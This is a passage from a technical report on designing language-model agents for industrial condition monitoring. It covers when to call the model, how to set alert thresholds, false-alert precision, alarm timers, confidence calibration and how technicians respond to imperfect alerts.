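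The examples helped far more than the extra roles. On another 60 scenarios, a single call with the same examples and voting got 59 right (98.3%), and the full panel got all 60. In their basic versions, the panel took about 88 seconds per set of readings, the single call 18 seconds and the random forest 0.18 milliseconds. To check 500 machines every half hour, a plant would need to keep about five single calls running at once, or about 25 panels.

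Narisetty and colleagues recommend making a single call by default and calling the full panel only when the Sentinel raises an alert. They argue that the panel is still worth having for oversight, because each role leaves its own record and the Guardian can stop a dangerous remedy even if the diagnosis is wrong. In the 200-scenario test without examples, the Guardian vetoed 14 of the 185 actions on which it gave a readable verdict. The proposed saving depends on the confidence gate, because without one the Opus Sentinel would have called the panel in most of the healthy polls.

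These results come from a simulator whose data a classifier could distinguish perfectly from real refrigerator data. The one test on real readings used a conventional statistical detector instead of a language model. The researchers trained it on 281 sets of healthy readings from a real refrigerator, and it raised a false alarm on 6.4% of another 188 healthy sets. It also detected every simulated fault they added to the real data. A 6.4% false-alarm rate is much too high for messages to technicians, but using the detector to decide when to call the language model would cut 24,000 calls a day on healthy machines to about 1,500.

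### A cheap detector that calls the model

The trigger is the rule or small model that decides whether to call the language model. It scores every new reading. When the score crosses a threshold, software sends the recent readings and relevant records to the language model, which investigates and either alerts someone or dismisses the suspicion.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for machines that move long sheets of film over rollers. A statistical check runs continuously and reacts when performance departs from its baseline by more than two standard deviations. Language-model agents then try to retune the controller and diagnose the cause. The system sends a maintenance alert if retuning fails and otherwise only logs the diagnosis. Retuning before alerting is risky for a worn bearing, because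 the retuned controller could compensate for the wear and keep performance normal while the damage grows. The researchers tested the controllers in simulation but did not measure the monitoring's false alerts or delays.

The closest direct comparison of timers and triggers is *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026), which used simulated data from jet engines as they wore out. A small neural network predicted each engine's behaviour, and the gap between the prediction and the reading gave an anomaly score. Calling the language model whenever this score crossed a threshold missed fewer than 5% of critical events and used the model on 6.2% of readings. A trigger that also adapted its threshold missed 3.2% and used the model on 8.9%. Calling the model on every reading missed no critical events but cost ten times as much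 as the adaptive trigger.

Calling the language model on 5% of readings, either periodically or at random, detected almost nothing in the same test. That result probably understates how well periodic calls detect slow wear, since a damaged bearing will still be damaged at the next call. It is more relevant to brief events, such as a pressure spike that ends before the next call.

A trigger can also call the model too often. Wang derives a minimum gap between calls, assuming that the score drops after each one. If the score drops to *s*, can rise by at most *r* per reading and has to reach a threshold *L*, the next call comes at least (*L* − *s*)/*r* readings later. With a threshold of 5, a drop to 1 and a maximum rise of 0.5, the gap is at least eight readings. The assumption fails for a damaged bearing, because its score stays high until someone repairs the bearing. The designer therefore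 needs a separate rule that limits repeat calls about the same fault.

Screening saves the most when there is a lot of data. The security system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* received 422,509 events a day. Its detectors reduced these to 4,732 signals, and further software combined them until only 85 alerts a day needed the language model. The detectors cost $0.0001 a day to run, and the model calls cost $0.07 or $0.76, depending on the model. Sending every event to the model at the same price per call would have cost roughly $340 to $3,800 a day. *FAME* (2026), which looks for faults in computer log messages, shows a similar difference in cost. Even with the cheaper language models, reading every line cost $837 to $1,675 per run, compared with $10.23 for a small detector, including training. The language models caught every anomaly but also flagged many normal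 lines.

A trigger can also select the language model's input. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small graph model for assistants that offer help with office work. The graph links each event, such as opening a file, to the files, applications and web pages involved. For each new event, the graph model estimates whether help is needed and ranks the linked items by relevance. This took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 to 3,927 milliseconds for triggers based on language models.

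The researchers combined this trigger with 14 language models. Precision, the share of alerts or suggestions that are correct, improved for all 14. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 15% to 57%, while recall, the share of real cases that the system catches, fell from 99% to 97%. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 16.7 points. Part of that gain came from a different prompt. The average gain was 12.7 points over models that had the same style instructions but decided when to speak without the trigger.

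Better timing accounted for only part of the improvement. Removing the trigger but keeping the selected context lowered F1 by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 8.6 points for keeping the trigger but replacing the context with random items. For the pump, finding the earlier bearing failure and the lubrication procedure may matter as much as choosing when to call the model.

The data come from desktop work, where missing a chance to help does little harm. Given one event that required help and one that did not, the graph model ranked the one that required help higher about 74% of the time. That may be good enough for an office assistant, but a plant that relied on such a trigger would have to set the threshold very low to avoid missing faults.

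The trigger does not have to be a neural network, and language models can help write it. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to plan and code a detector in advance, and the code can then run without them. Simple rules can also work well, but they may be fragile. In *Onnes*, hand-written physics rules classified 91.5% of the faults correctly on clean data but failed almost completely when the researchers added 20% sensor noise. The random forest performed much better on the noisy data.

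### What happens when both stages must agree

If the model can dismiss what the trigger finds, a fault produces an alert only when both stages recognize it. Let *R*₁ be the share of faults that set off the trigger, and *R*₂ the share of those that the model then confirms. The recall of the whole system is

*R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂.

Suppose the trigger catches 98% of faults and the model 95%, and their errors are independent. The combined recall is then *R* = 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93. Out of 1,000 faults, 980 reach the model and it confirms 931, so the plant misses 69 faults instead of the 20 it would miss with the trigger alone. If both stages tend to miss the same faint faults, the loss is smaller, but recall can't exceed 0.95.

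This loss is worth accepting because false alerts also have to pass both stages. If the trigger fires on 6.4% of healthy checks and the model dismisses nine in ten of those, 24,000 checks produce about 150 false alerts instead of 1,500. The model can reduce that number further, but it can't detect faults that the trigger missed.

It therefore makes sense to set the trigger's threshold low. At the prices above, 1,000 extra calls cost between $0.80 and $9, far less than missing one failing bearing. The model's ability to dismiss alerts also needs a limit. Wang checked 1,600 diagnoses by language models and found 20 safety-critical cases in which the model reported low or medium severity although the anomaly score was high. Wang's remedy is to escalate automatically when the score is high but the severity rating is low. The security system goes further and sends rare, severe signals down a fast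 path that bypasses the model.

### A standard alarm that the model explains

In the third design, the control system or condition monitoring software raises the alarm as usual, other software gathers the relevant readings and records, and the model writes an explanation. Emerson's and NVIDIA's alarm agents can both work this way. Because the model doesn't affect whether the alarm sounds, recall and detection delay stay the same as for the original alarm, and so does the number of false alarms unless someone improves the alarm itself.

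In *Detect First, Explain Later*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) built such a system to detect cyberattacks on industrial equipment. Fixed rules describe how readings should relate. For example, opening a valve should increase the flow, and a tank's level should change in line with its inflow. Such rules target contradictions like the false valve signal at Milford Haven. The software also keeps a memory of recent violations to distinguish a brief fluctuation from a lasting problem, and the detector failed completely without it.

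On two public datasets, the rules with memory raised 4 and 21 false alarms, compared with 328 and 127 for Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector. These results are for detecting attacks, so they are little evidence of how well the rules would detect slow mechanical wear. GPT-5-mini then explained the violations but could not change the detector's decision. It had to cite the rules involved, which lets an operator check its reasoning. The researchers limited it to one call every 60 time steps and 20 calls per data file, and each call took one to two seconds.

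Limits of this kind matter in plants with too many alarms. The power-station unit that averaged 119 alarms every ten minutes would generate about 17,000 explanations a day, compared with the 24,000 calls needed to poll 500 machines. At Milford Haven, explaining each of the 275 alarms separately at 18 seconds per call would have taken 82 minutes of model time for a burst that lasted less than 11 minutes. Running eight calls at once would have kept up, but the two operators would still have had 275 explanations to read. The software therefore has to group related alarms before it calls the model.

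A language model typically fails by giving a confident explanation that names the wrong part. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, a small, older model with seven billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about which sensor readings accompany which machine faults. It scored 55% without special training and 88% after training on similar questions. When the researchers reworded the questions and shuffled the answers, the trained model's score fell to about 40%. Larger models may do better, but a plant should still test the explanations on alarm messages that use its own systems' wording.

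### Combining the designs

A plant can use different designs for different machines and faults. If a fault leaves only minutes to respond, a conventional alarm should reach the operator immediately, and the explanation can come later. For slow wear, the condition monitoring system already acts as a trigger. The designer can lower its threshold for calling the model without lowering the threshold for contacting a technician.

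Polling is useful as a backup for faults that the trigger was not designed to find. Polling each machine once a day would take 500 calls a day in a plant with 500 machines, or about $4.50 at the Gemini 4 price. The findings could go to the analyst's morning list, where a false alert takes a few minutes to check and wakes nobody up. The poll should read the machine's data directly, including readings that the trigger ignores, because a summary of the trigger's output would leave out whatever the trigger missed.

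## Setting detection thresholds and estimating how many alerts will be false

All these designs need thresholds, such as the vibration level that triggers a call to the model or the confidence at which the agent messages a technician. No setting avoids every error, because healthy machines sometimes give high readings and damaged ones low readings.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the cooling-water pump's vibration averages 2.0 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the bearing is healthy, and 3.0 mm/s with a standard deviation of 1.0 when it is damaged. If both sets of readings follow bell curves, they overlap, and a reading of 2.8 mm/s could easily come from a healthy or a damaged bearing. For an alert limit *L*, let *p* be the share of readings from a healthy bearing that are above *L* (the false-positive rate) and *q* the share of readings from a damaged bearing that are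 below it. Raising *L* lowers *p* and raises *q*.

It also delays detection. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, shows that if readings are independent, the alert comes on average *q*/(1 − *q*) readings after the first faulty one.

| Limit | Healthy readings above it | Faulty readings below it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm/s | 15.9% | 31% | 0.4 readings |
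| 3.0 mm/s | 2.3% | 50% | 1.0 readings |
| 3.5 mm/s | 0.13% | 69% | 2.2 readings |
| 4.0 mm/s | 0.003% | 84% | 5.3 readings |

If the sensor takes a reading every second, raising the limit from 3.5 to 4.0 mm/s delays the alert by three seconds, which for a worn bearing is well worth accepting in exchange for fewer false alerts. If it takes a reading every half hour, the delay is about an hour and a half.

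Moving the limit to reduce false alerts increases missed faults, and vice versa. To reduce both, the designer has to separate the curves for healthy and damaged bearings, for example by measuring vibration at the frequency of the bearing's knocks instead of overall vibration. The curves are closest together when damage has just begun, so the earliest warnings are the least reliable.

### Why a good detector can still produce mostly false alerts

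The plant in the previous section checks 500 machines every half hour, or 24,000 checks a day. Suppose its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%, and that a new fault develops somewhere in the plant every two days. On an average day:

- False alerts: 24,000 × 0.001 = 24
- Correct alerts: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- Precision: 0.475 / (0.475 + 24) ≈ 1.9%

Technicians would find a real fault behind about one alert in 50, although the detector is right about 99.9% of healthy checks. In general, if *R* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *π* the share of checks that coincide with a new fault, then

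precision = *Rπ* / (*Rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Here *π* is 1 in 48,000, so false alerts dominate unless *f* is also tiny.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 2.4 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 0.24 | 66% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises precision almost ninefold, but five in six alerts are still false. Improving recall from 95% to 100% would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

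A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is already hard to achieve. Adnan mentions limits three standard deviations either side of the average as a normal choice. With bell-shaped noise, those limits give a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, or 65 false alerts a day. The detector that Narisetty and colleagues tested on real refrigerator data had a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, which would give it a precision of about 0.03% in this plant.

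Precision also depends on which machine the alert concerns. The average machine here has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a fault on a given day. If maintenance records put the chance at 1 in 20 for a badly lubricated pump, its 48 daily checks would produce an average of 0.048 false alerts and 0.0475 correct ones. An alert about that pump would therefore be right about half the time. Unlike a fixed vibration limit, an agent that reads maintenance records can take this difference into account.

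### What the calculation assumes

The plant would average 24 false alerts a day whether or not the errors are independent, but how the alerts are spread over time depends on whether they are. With independent errors, most days would bring between 14 and 34 false alerts. If a hot afternoon disturbs a hundred machines at once, the plant might have several quiet days and then a hundred alerts in an hour.

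The calculation also counts one alert per fault. If nobody repairs a damaged bearing for a week, the agent checks it 336 times and could send about 320 messages. Counting every message would raise the plant's apparent precision to 87%, even though the agent had found no more faults and raised no fewer false alerts. Loose cables produce repeated messages too, so it is better to count each continuous episode once, whether real or false. *The False Alarms induced by Gaussian Noise in Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2022) makes the same point about physics experiments, where one noise peak can stay above the threshold for many samples but should count as a single false alarm.

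Finally, the 95% recall must count only alerts that arrive in time to act. A detector that recognizes 95% of damaged bearings, but often only after they seize, has a much lower recall for maintenance.

### Monitoring many channels

The 0.1% in the example applies to a whole check, but a check usually covers several measurements. Suppose it compares 20 channels with limits two standard deviations above and below their averages. A healthy channel with bell-shaped noise falls outside those limits 4.55% of the time. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

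1 − (1 − 0.0455)²⁰ ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of checks on healthy machines would therefore have at least one reading outside the limits, or some 14,500 checks a day. Limits at three standard deviations reduce this to about 5%, or still nearly 1,300 checks. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole check at 0.1%, each channel can have a rate of only about 0.005%. This requires limits about 4.1 standard deviations from the average, and faint faults would then take much longer to detect.

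The same arithmetic applies when a language model reads a summary of the channels. Most healthy summaries will contain at least one value that looks unusual on its own, so the summary should include how often such values occur on healthy machines.

Channels that measure the same thing need less drastic treatment. Wang and colleagues studied a power-station unit with three sensors for main steam temperature, each with its own high and low alarm. Noise sometimes set off only one of them, which gave operators no reason to act. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the sensors into one high and one low alarm. If each sensor wrongly exceeds its limit 5% of the time, independently of the others, an alarm that needs only one sensor over the limit would go off wrongly 14% of the time, while one that needs at least two would do so 0.7% of the time.

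Another approach is to test whether the channels still move together as they normally do. Kondaveeti (2013), in *Advanced Analysis and Redesign of Industrial Alarm Systems*, uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that models the usual relationships between channels and reduces departures from them to one or two numbers. In two simulations and an industrial pump case, monitoring these numbers gave fewer false and missed alarms than monitoring each channel separately. The method can also detect a fault when every reading is within its own limits but the combination is abnormal.

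### Chattering alarms

An alarm chatters when it repeatedly switches on and off within a short time, usually because a noisy reading is close to the alarm limit. Wang and colleagues cite one estimate that chattering accounts for 10–60% of alarms, and an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which the average was above 70%.

At one power station, a temperature-spread alarm came on 105 times in an hour. Its limit was a difference of 8 °C between the hottest and coldest of 54 sensors, so noise in any of them could widen the gap. None of the alarms lasted longer than two samples, so requiring three consecutive samples above the limit would have prevented them all.

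### Deadbands and delay timers

A deadband is the margin between the limit that raises an alarm and the lower one that clears it. Suppose wear has raised the pump's average vibration to the upper limit of 3.0 mm/s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm/s. Let *a* be the chance that a reading is above the upper limit and *b* the chance that it is below the lower one. In Adnan's model, new alarms occur at an average rate of *ab*/(*a* + *b*) per reading. Without a deadband, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and the alarm comes on once every four readings on average. With a deadband of 1.0 mm/s, *b* falls to 0.023 and the alarm comes on once every 46 readings.

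The deadband doesn't prevent the first alarm, so it does little to reduce isolated false alerts and doesn't delay the first warning of a real fault. The drawback is that the alarm stays on longer after the machine recovers.

An off-delay timer works similarly but uses time instead of distance, so the alarm clears only after *m* consecutive readings below the limit. Dunn and Sands, co-chairs of ISA's alarm committee, write in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that a deadband of 1% or an off-delay of five seconds greatly reduces chattering. An off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster of chattering alarms into one.

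An on-delay timer targets the false alert itself, because the alarm comes on only after *n* consecutive readings above the limit. If each healthy reading exceeds the limit with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* in a row do so is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 3, this is

0.05³ = 0.000125.

In the example plant, 24,000 checks a day with a 5% false-positive rate would produce 1,200 false alerts a day. Requiring three consecutive positive checks before alerting would reduce that to about three.

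The timer also delays real alerts, often by more than its nominal length. If each faulty reading exceeds the limit with probability *d*, the average number of readings needed for *n* in a row is

(1 − *dⁿ*) / ((1 − *d*)*dⁿ*).

For the pump, a 5% false-positive rate corresponds to a limit of about 2.8 mm/s, which 57% of faulty readings exceed. The average wait for an alert is about 1.8 readings without a timer and 10 with a three-reading timer, because every low reading restarts the count. The delay hardly matters with a reading every second, but with half-hourly polls the alert would come, on average, more than four hours after the first faulty reading.

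In this example, raising the limit to about 3.8 mm/s would reduce false alerts as much as the timer does, with an average wait of only five readings. The timer works better when false alerts come from brief spikes that would cross even a high limit, or when a fault produces a small but steady rise.

Adnan proposes choosing the timer from explicit targets. In one example, the designer wants false alarms at most 4% of the time, missed alarms at most 3% of the time and an average delay of at most six samples. On- and off-delays of three samples leave both error rates at 6.4%. Five-sample delays reduce both rates to 1.0% but raise the average delay to 7.7 samples. Only four-sample delays meet all three targets, with error rates of 2.6% and an average delay of five samples. If no timer meets the targets, the designer has to relax one of them or find a better measurement.

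A less strict timer requires, say, two of the last three readings to exceed the limit, so one low reading doesn't restart the count. The same idea works on a model's output. In *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on business processes, an alarm goes off only if the predicted probability of a bad outcome stays above a threshold for several consecutive events. A monitoring agent could likewise wait until it detects slow wear in two consecutive checks before messaging a technician.

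For ordinary plant signals, Kondaveeti gives starting values from the alarm standards of the time. The deadbands are percentages of the signal's operating range.

| Signal | Deadband | On-delay or off-delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Level | 5% | 60 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

Engineers need to check these values against how fast the process can become dangerous. A 60-second on-delay is harmless if a tank takes an hour to overflow, but not if the tank overflows in two minutes.

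### Why correlated noise weakens the timer

The figure of 0.000125 holds only if readings are independent. Disturbances often last longer than one sample, as when a passing truck shakes the floor or a change in load raises vibration for several minutes. Suppose healthy readings still exceed the limit 5% of the time, but after one high reading there is a 70% chance that the next is also high. The chance of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245, almost 200 times the figure for independent readings. Even if the plant counted each run of high readings as one alert, it would have about 180 false alerts a day instead of three.

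Delaying alarms can bring only a modest benefit in practice. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a 14-second delay in an intensive care unit cut false alarms by 50%, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. If the noise had been independent from second to second, a delay of a few seconds would have removed almost all the false alarms.

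Overlapping polls have the same problem. Successive polls by the refrigerator agent shared seven-eighths of their data, so a noisy hour that caused one false detection could easily cause three in a row. Requiring three polls in a row to agree before alerting would therefore add an hour's delay and might remove few false alerts.

*Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) found that strong positive correlation between successive readings increased both false alarms and detection delay. The safest way to set a limit is to measure its false-alarm rate directly. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) simulates long periods of normal operation at many thresholds, records the false-alarm rate for each and chooses the threshold that gives the desired rate. A plant with months of recordings from healthy equipment can replay them in the same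 way, with its alert timers applied.

### Filters and limits that follow the operating state

A moving-average filter replaces each reading with the average of the last *m*. If the noise is independent, this divides its standard deviation by √*m*. Averaging four readings of the pump's vibration therefore halves the standard deviation for both healthy and faulty operation. A limit of 2.75 mm/s then gives the same 0.13% false-positive rate as 3.5 mm/s did without the filter, but only 31% of faulty averages fall below the new limit, whereas 69% of single faulty readings fell below the old one.

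Averaging delays alarms because, just after a fault begins, the average still includes healthy readings. In one of Adnan's simulations, averaging eight samples reduced false alarms from 39 to zero and missed alarms from 263 to 31, but delayed the alarm by six seconds. Filters are also less effective when noise is correlated, because successive readings add less new information. For a bearing, software should average the extracted vibration level, because averaging the raw waveform can remove the knocks that indicate a fault.

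Filters and timers don't prevent alarms caused by accurate, expected readings. At a power station Wang and colleagues describe, the water level in the boiler dropped and the operators' demand for flow from a feedwater pump rose quickly. The flow exceeded its fixed limit of 560 tonnes an hour and set off a high alarm, although the pump was delivering what the operators had asked for. When the pump later shut down, the flow fell below its lower limit and set off another needless alarm.

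The current drawn by a smaller pump upstream rose in proportion to the flow throughout. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest limits that follow the current. If *F* is the flow, *I* the current, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to normal operation, the alarm would sound only when the pump is running and

|*F* − (*a* + *bI*)| > *c*.

This would have prevented both alarms, and it could also detect a flow that is too low for the current even when that flow is within the fixed limits. If a machine runs at several speeds, the designer can set a separate vibration limit for each speed, such as *L*ₛ = *μ*ₛ + 3*σ*ₛ, where *μ*ₛ and *σ*ₛ are the average and standard deviation of the vibration at speed *s* when the machine is healthy.

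Checking whether equipment is running before raising an alarm can remove many alarms. Dunn and Sands cite a survey in which about 30% of alarms that had stayed on for more than a day concerned equipment that was off because nobody needed it. But this method depends on a correct state signal. If a plant wrongly records a running pump as stopped, it will silence alarms that operators need. Limits that continually adjust to recent data can rise along with slow wear and never detect it, so the healthy baseline should come from a period when someone had confirmed the machine's condition.

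### What a confidence of 80% should mean

A language model can attach a confidence to its verdict, and the designer can set an alert threshold on it. The Onnes study did this with levels of low, medium and high. Percentages are useful as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the faults an agent reports at 80% confidence are real, 60% of those at 60% are real, and so on. With calibrated percentages, a designer can weigh the chance of a fault against the disruption an alert would cause.

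A common measure is the expected calibration error. Software sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b*, *N* the total, *a*ᵦ the share that were correct and *c*ᵦ the average confidence. If an agent reports 100 faults at 90% confidence and technicians confirm 60, the error is 30 percentage points.

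In the example plant, an agent that gave every alert a confidence of 1.9% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which alert to check first. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a study of faults in computer logs, therefore also uses the Brier score, which rewards separating real faults from false ones. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for none). The study also measures the average confidence of wrong answers, because overconfidence is especially harmful when a model misses a fault.

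A model that is well calibrated on a test set can be poorly calibrated in a plant if faults are rarer there. Suppose half the cases in the test set are faults, and 80% of the cases to which the model gives an 80% probability of a fault are real faults. The model then gives that answer four times as often for faults as for healthy cases. If it reviews the example plant's alerts, where the odds of a real fault are 0.475 to 24, an answer of 80% raises the odds to 1.9 to 24, so only about 7% of those alerts would be real.

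### How well language models state their confidence

There is little direct evidence on sensor data. In *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025), language models estimated hard-to-measure quantities from other process readings and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence fell as the researchers removed up to half of the data, and errors were smaller when confidence was higher, so the scores carried some information about accuracy. But most scores were between 0.8 and 1, and the analysis did not establish that a score of 0.8 meant being right 80% of the time. The models were also estimating quantities, not detecting faults.

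*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know which sensor readings reveal which machine faults, using multiple-choice questions with two to five options. The ten best models averaged 53.5%, and three human experts averaged 60.2%. To include the right answer 90% of the time, the models had to select three options on average, so an agent that names a single cause with high confidence would often be overconfident. Newer models may know more, and the study did not test whether models can state their confidence accurately.

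Results outside industry are worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 60 to 78 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, answered 15.7% of questions correctly. The calibration error of its stated confidence was 78 points, compared with 50 for the probabilities it assigned to its own output words. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. These figures come mainly from small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones, but they matter for a plant that runs a small model on its own computers.

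The problem may lie partly in how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested held well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the models' internal activity to bring stated confidence closer to that information substantially reduced the calibration error. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which plants that use a commercial model over the internet usually lack.

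Industrial agents already use confidence scores without testing their calibration. Li and colleagues' film-machine system assigns a confidence to each suspected cause based on the strength of the evidence, but they report no calibration test. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that calibration is widely seen as a prerequisite for safety-critical use, and finds that few studies have measured whether language models' fault reports are faithful to the underlying diagnosis.

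### Correcting the numbers

For a conventional classifier, engineers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) applies to fault diagnosis. The classifier gives each possible fault a score *zᵢ*, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

*Pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Engineers choose the temperature *T* that best fits a set of labelled cases kept apart from the final test. If two possible faults have scores of 4 and 1, the first has a probability of 95% at *T* = 1 and 82% at *T* = 2. The ranking of the faults stays the same, so adjusting *T* corrects the confidence but not a wrong diagnosis.

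If a language model's only measure of confidence is the percentage it states, the plant can record that percentage for each alert along with what the technician found. If 30 of the last 100 alerts at "90%" were real, the agent should show 30% instead. This correction takes time to build. Even 100 alerts at one confidence level leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the example plant, with 0.475 correct alerts a day, would need seven months to collect 100 correct alerts across all levels. Until then, listing the evidence for a fault is more honest than giving a percentage.

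## Predicting how workers will respond to an agent that is sometimes wrong

In the example plant, where the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one alert in 50 concerns a real fault. The detector catches 95% of real faults, but this helps little if technicians have stopped inspecting machines by the time it reports one. A designer therefore has to predict how people will respond as well as what errors the agent will make. Psychologists have studied how people respond to imperfect alerts for decades, though mostly with students doing simulated tasks.

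### Three problems called alert fatigue

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that many publications use the term "alarm fatigue" without ever defining it properly. The term covers at least three problems, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| | Learned distrust | Overload | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Earlier alerts that turned out to be false | Too many alerts or other tasks at once | Long hours, night work or monotonous monitoring |
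| When responses are worst | After many false alerts, even on a quiet shift | When alerts arrive together, even if all are correct | Late in the shift, even if there have been few alerts |
| What a night's sleep changes | Little | Little, if the next shift is as busy | A lot |
| Remedy | Higher precision, and evidence the worker can check | Fewer alerts, grouped alerts or more staff | Breaks, rotation or shorter shifts |

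*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used clinicians' electronic records to test separately whether alert fatigue comes from overload or from desensitization to repeated alerts. A plant can run a similar test with its alert log. For each correct alert, it needs the response time, the share of that worker's recent alerts that were correct, the number of alerts in the previous hour and the hours since the shift began. If responses slow towards the end of every shift regardless of how accurate the recent alerts were, a more precise detector won't help much.

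Asking workers whether they feel fatigued is less reliable. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said staff had no fatigue from ineffective alerts because they did not rely on them. A technician who no longer reads the agent's messages might say the same. Overload also varies from day to day. Intensive-care nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) described a balance that changed with staffing and their patients' condition, so an alert volume that is manageable on one shift may be too high on the next.

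### Compliance and reliance

Learned distrust can affect two behaviours, which Meyer calls compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is refraining from action when it is silent. A technician complies by inspecting a pump after an alert, and relies on the agent by skipping a routine vibration check because it has reported nothing.

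In theory, the two should depend on different error rates. Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct:

negative predictive value = correct silences / (correct silences + missed faults).

When faults are rare, an alert is much less reliable than the absence of one. In the example plant, only 1.9% of alerts indicate a real fault, while only about one in a million checks that raise no alert misses a new fault. Ideal technicians would therefore doubt every alert but almost completely trust a check that raises none.

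An alert can be worth checking even if it is probably false. If an inspection costs *C* and finding a fault in time saves *S*, inspecting is worthwhile whenever precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is above *C*/*S*. For a $100 inspection and a $10,000 saving, the break-even precision is 1%, so technicians should inspect after every alert even when 98% are false. The experiments suggest that people seldom behave this way.

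### Whether false alerts and missed faults have separate effects

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested Meyer's distinction with 32 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that gave spoken alerts. Depending on the group, it was perfect, raised many false alerts or missed most failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

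The last column of the table gives *d*′, which measures how well people distinguished failures from normal readings. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the peaks of two overlapping bell curves like those for the healthy and damaged bearing, so a value of 0 means people did no better than guessing.

| Aid | Errors in 80 trials | Response time when the aid correctly raised an alert | *d*′ over all trials |
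|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 seconds on comparable trials | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 32 missed failures | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alerts | 32 false alerts | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Missed failures did not reduce compliance. Participants responded as quickly to the miss-prone aid's alerts as to the perfect aid's, because an alert from either was always correct. Participants whose aid gave false alerts took four times as long to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 35% of the false alerts, and their overall detection was worse than that of the group with no aid.

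False alerts also reduced reliance, even though this aid never missed a failure and participants could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them. Their joystick control was worse than with the perfect aid even on trials without an alert, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Missed failures reduced reliance too, as Meyer's distinction predicts. The joystick error was larger with false alerts than with misses (243 against 182), but the difference was not statistically significant.

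One weakness of the experiment is that the group with false alerts heard 72 alerts, while the group with missed failures heard eight. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the number of interruptions may have disrupted the joystick task, so part of the apparent distrust could have been overload. The groups were also small, with about eight students each.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoided this problem by showing a red or green cue with every image. Sixty undergraduates looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures and learned after each one whether they had been right. When green cues were correct 90% of the time, participants relied on them if 95% of red cues were correct, but not at all if only 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no measurable effect on compliance with the red ones.

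False alerts damage workers' use of the system more than missed faults do, because they can undermine trust in the system when it is silent as well as when it raises an alert. After a month of false alerts about pumps, technicians might resume the manual rounds that the agent was supposed to replace. The rounds would take time, though they might also find some of the faults the agent misses.

### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

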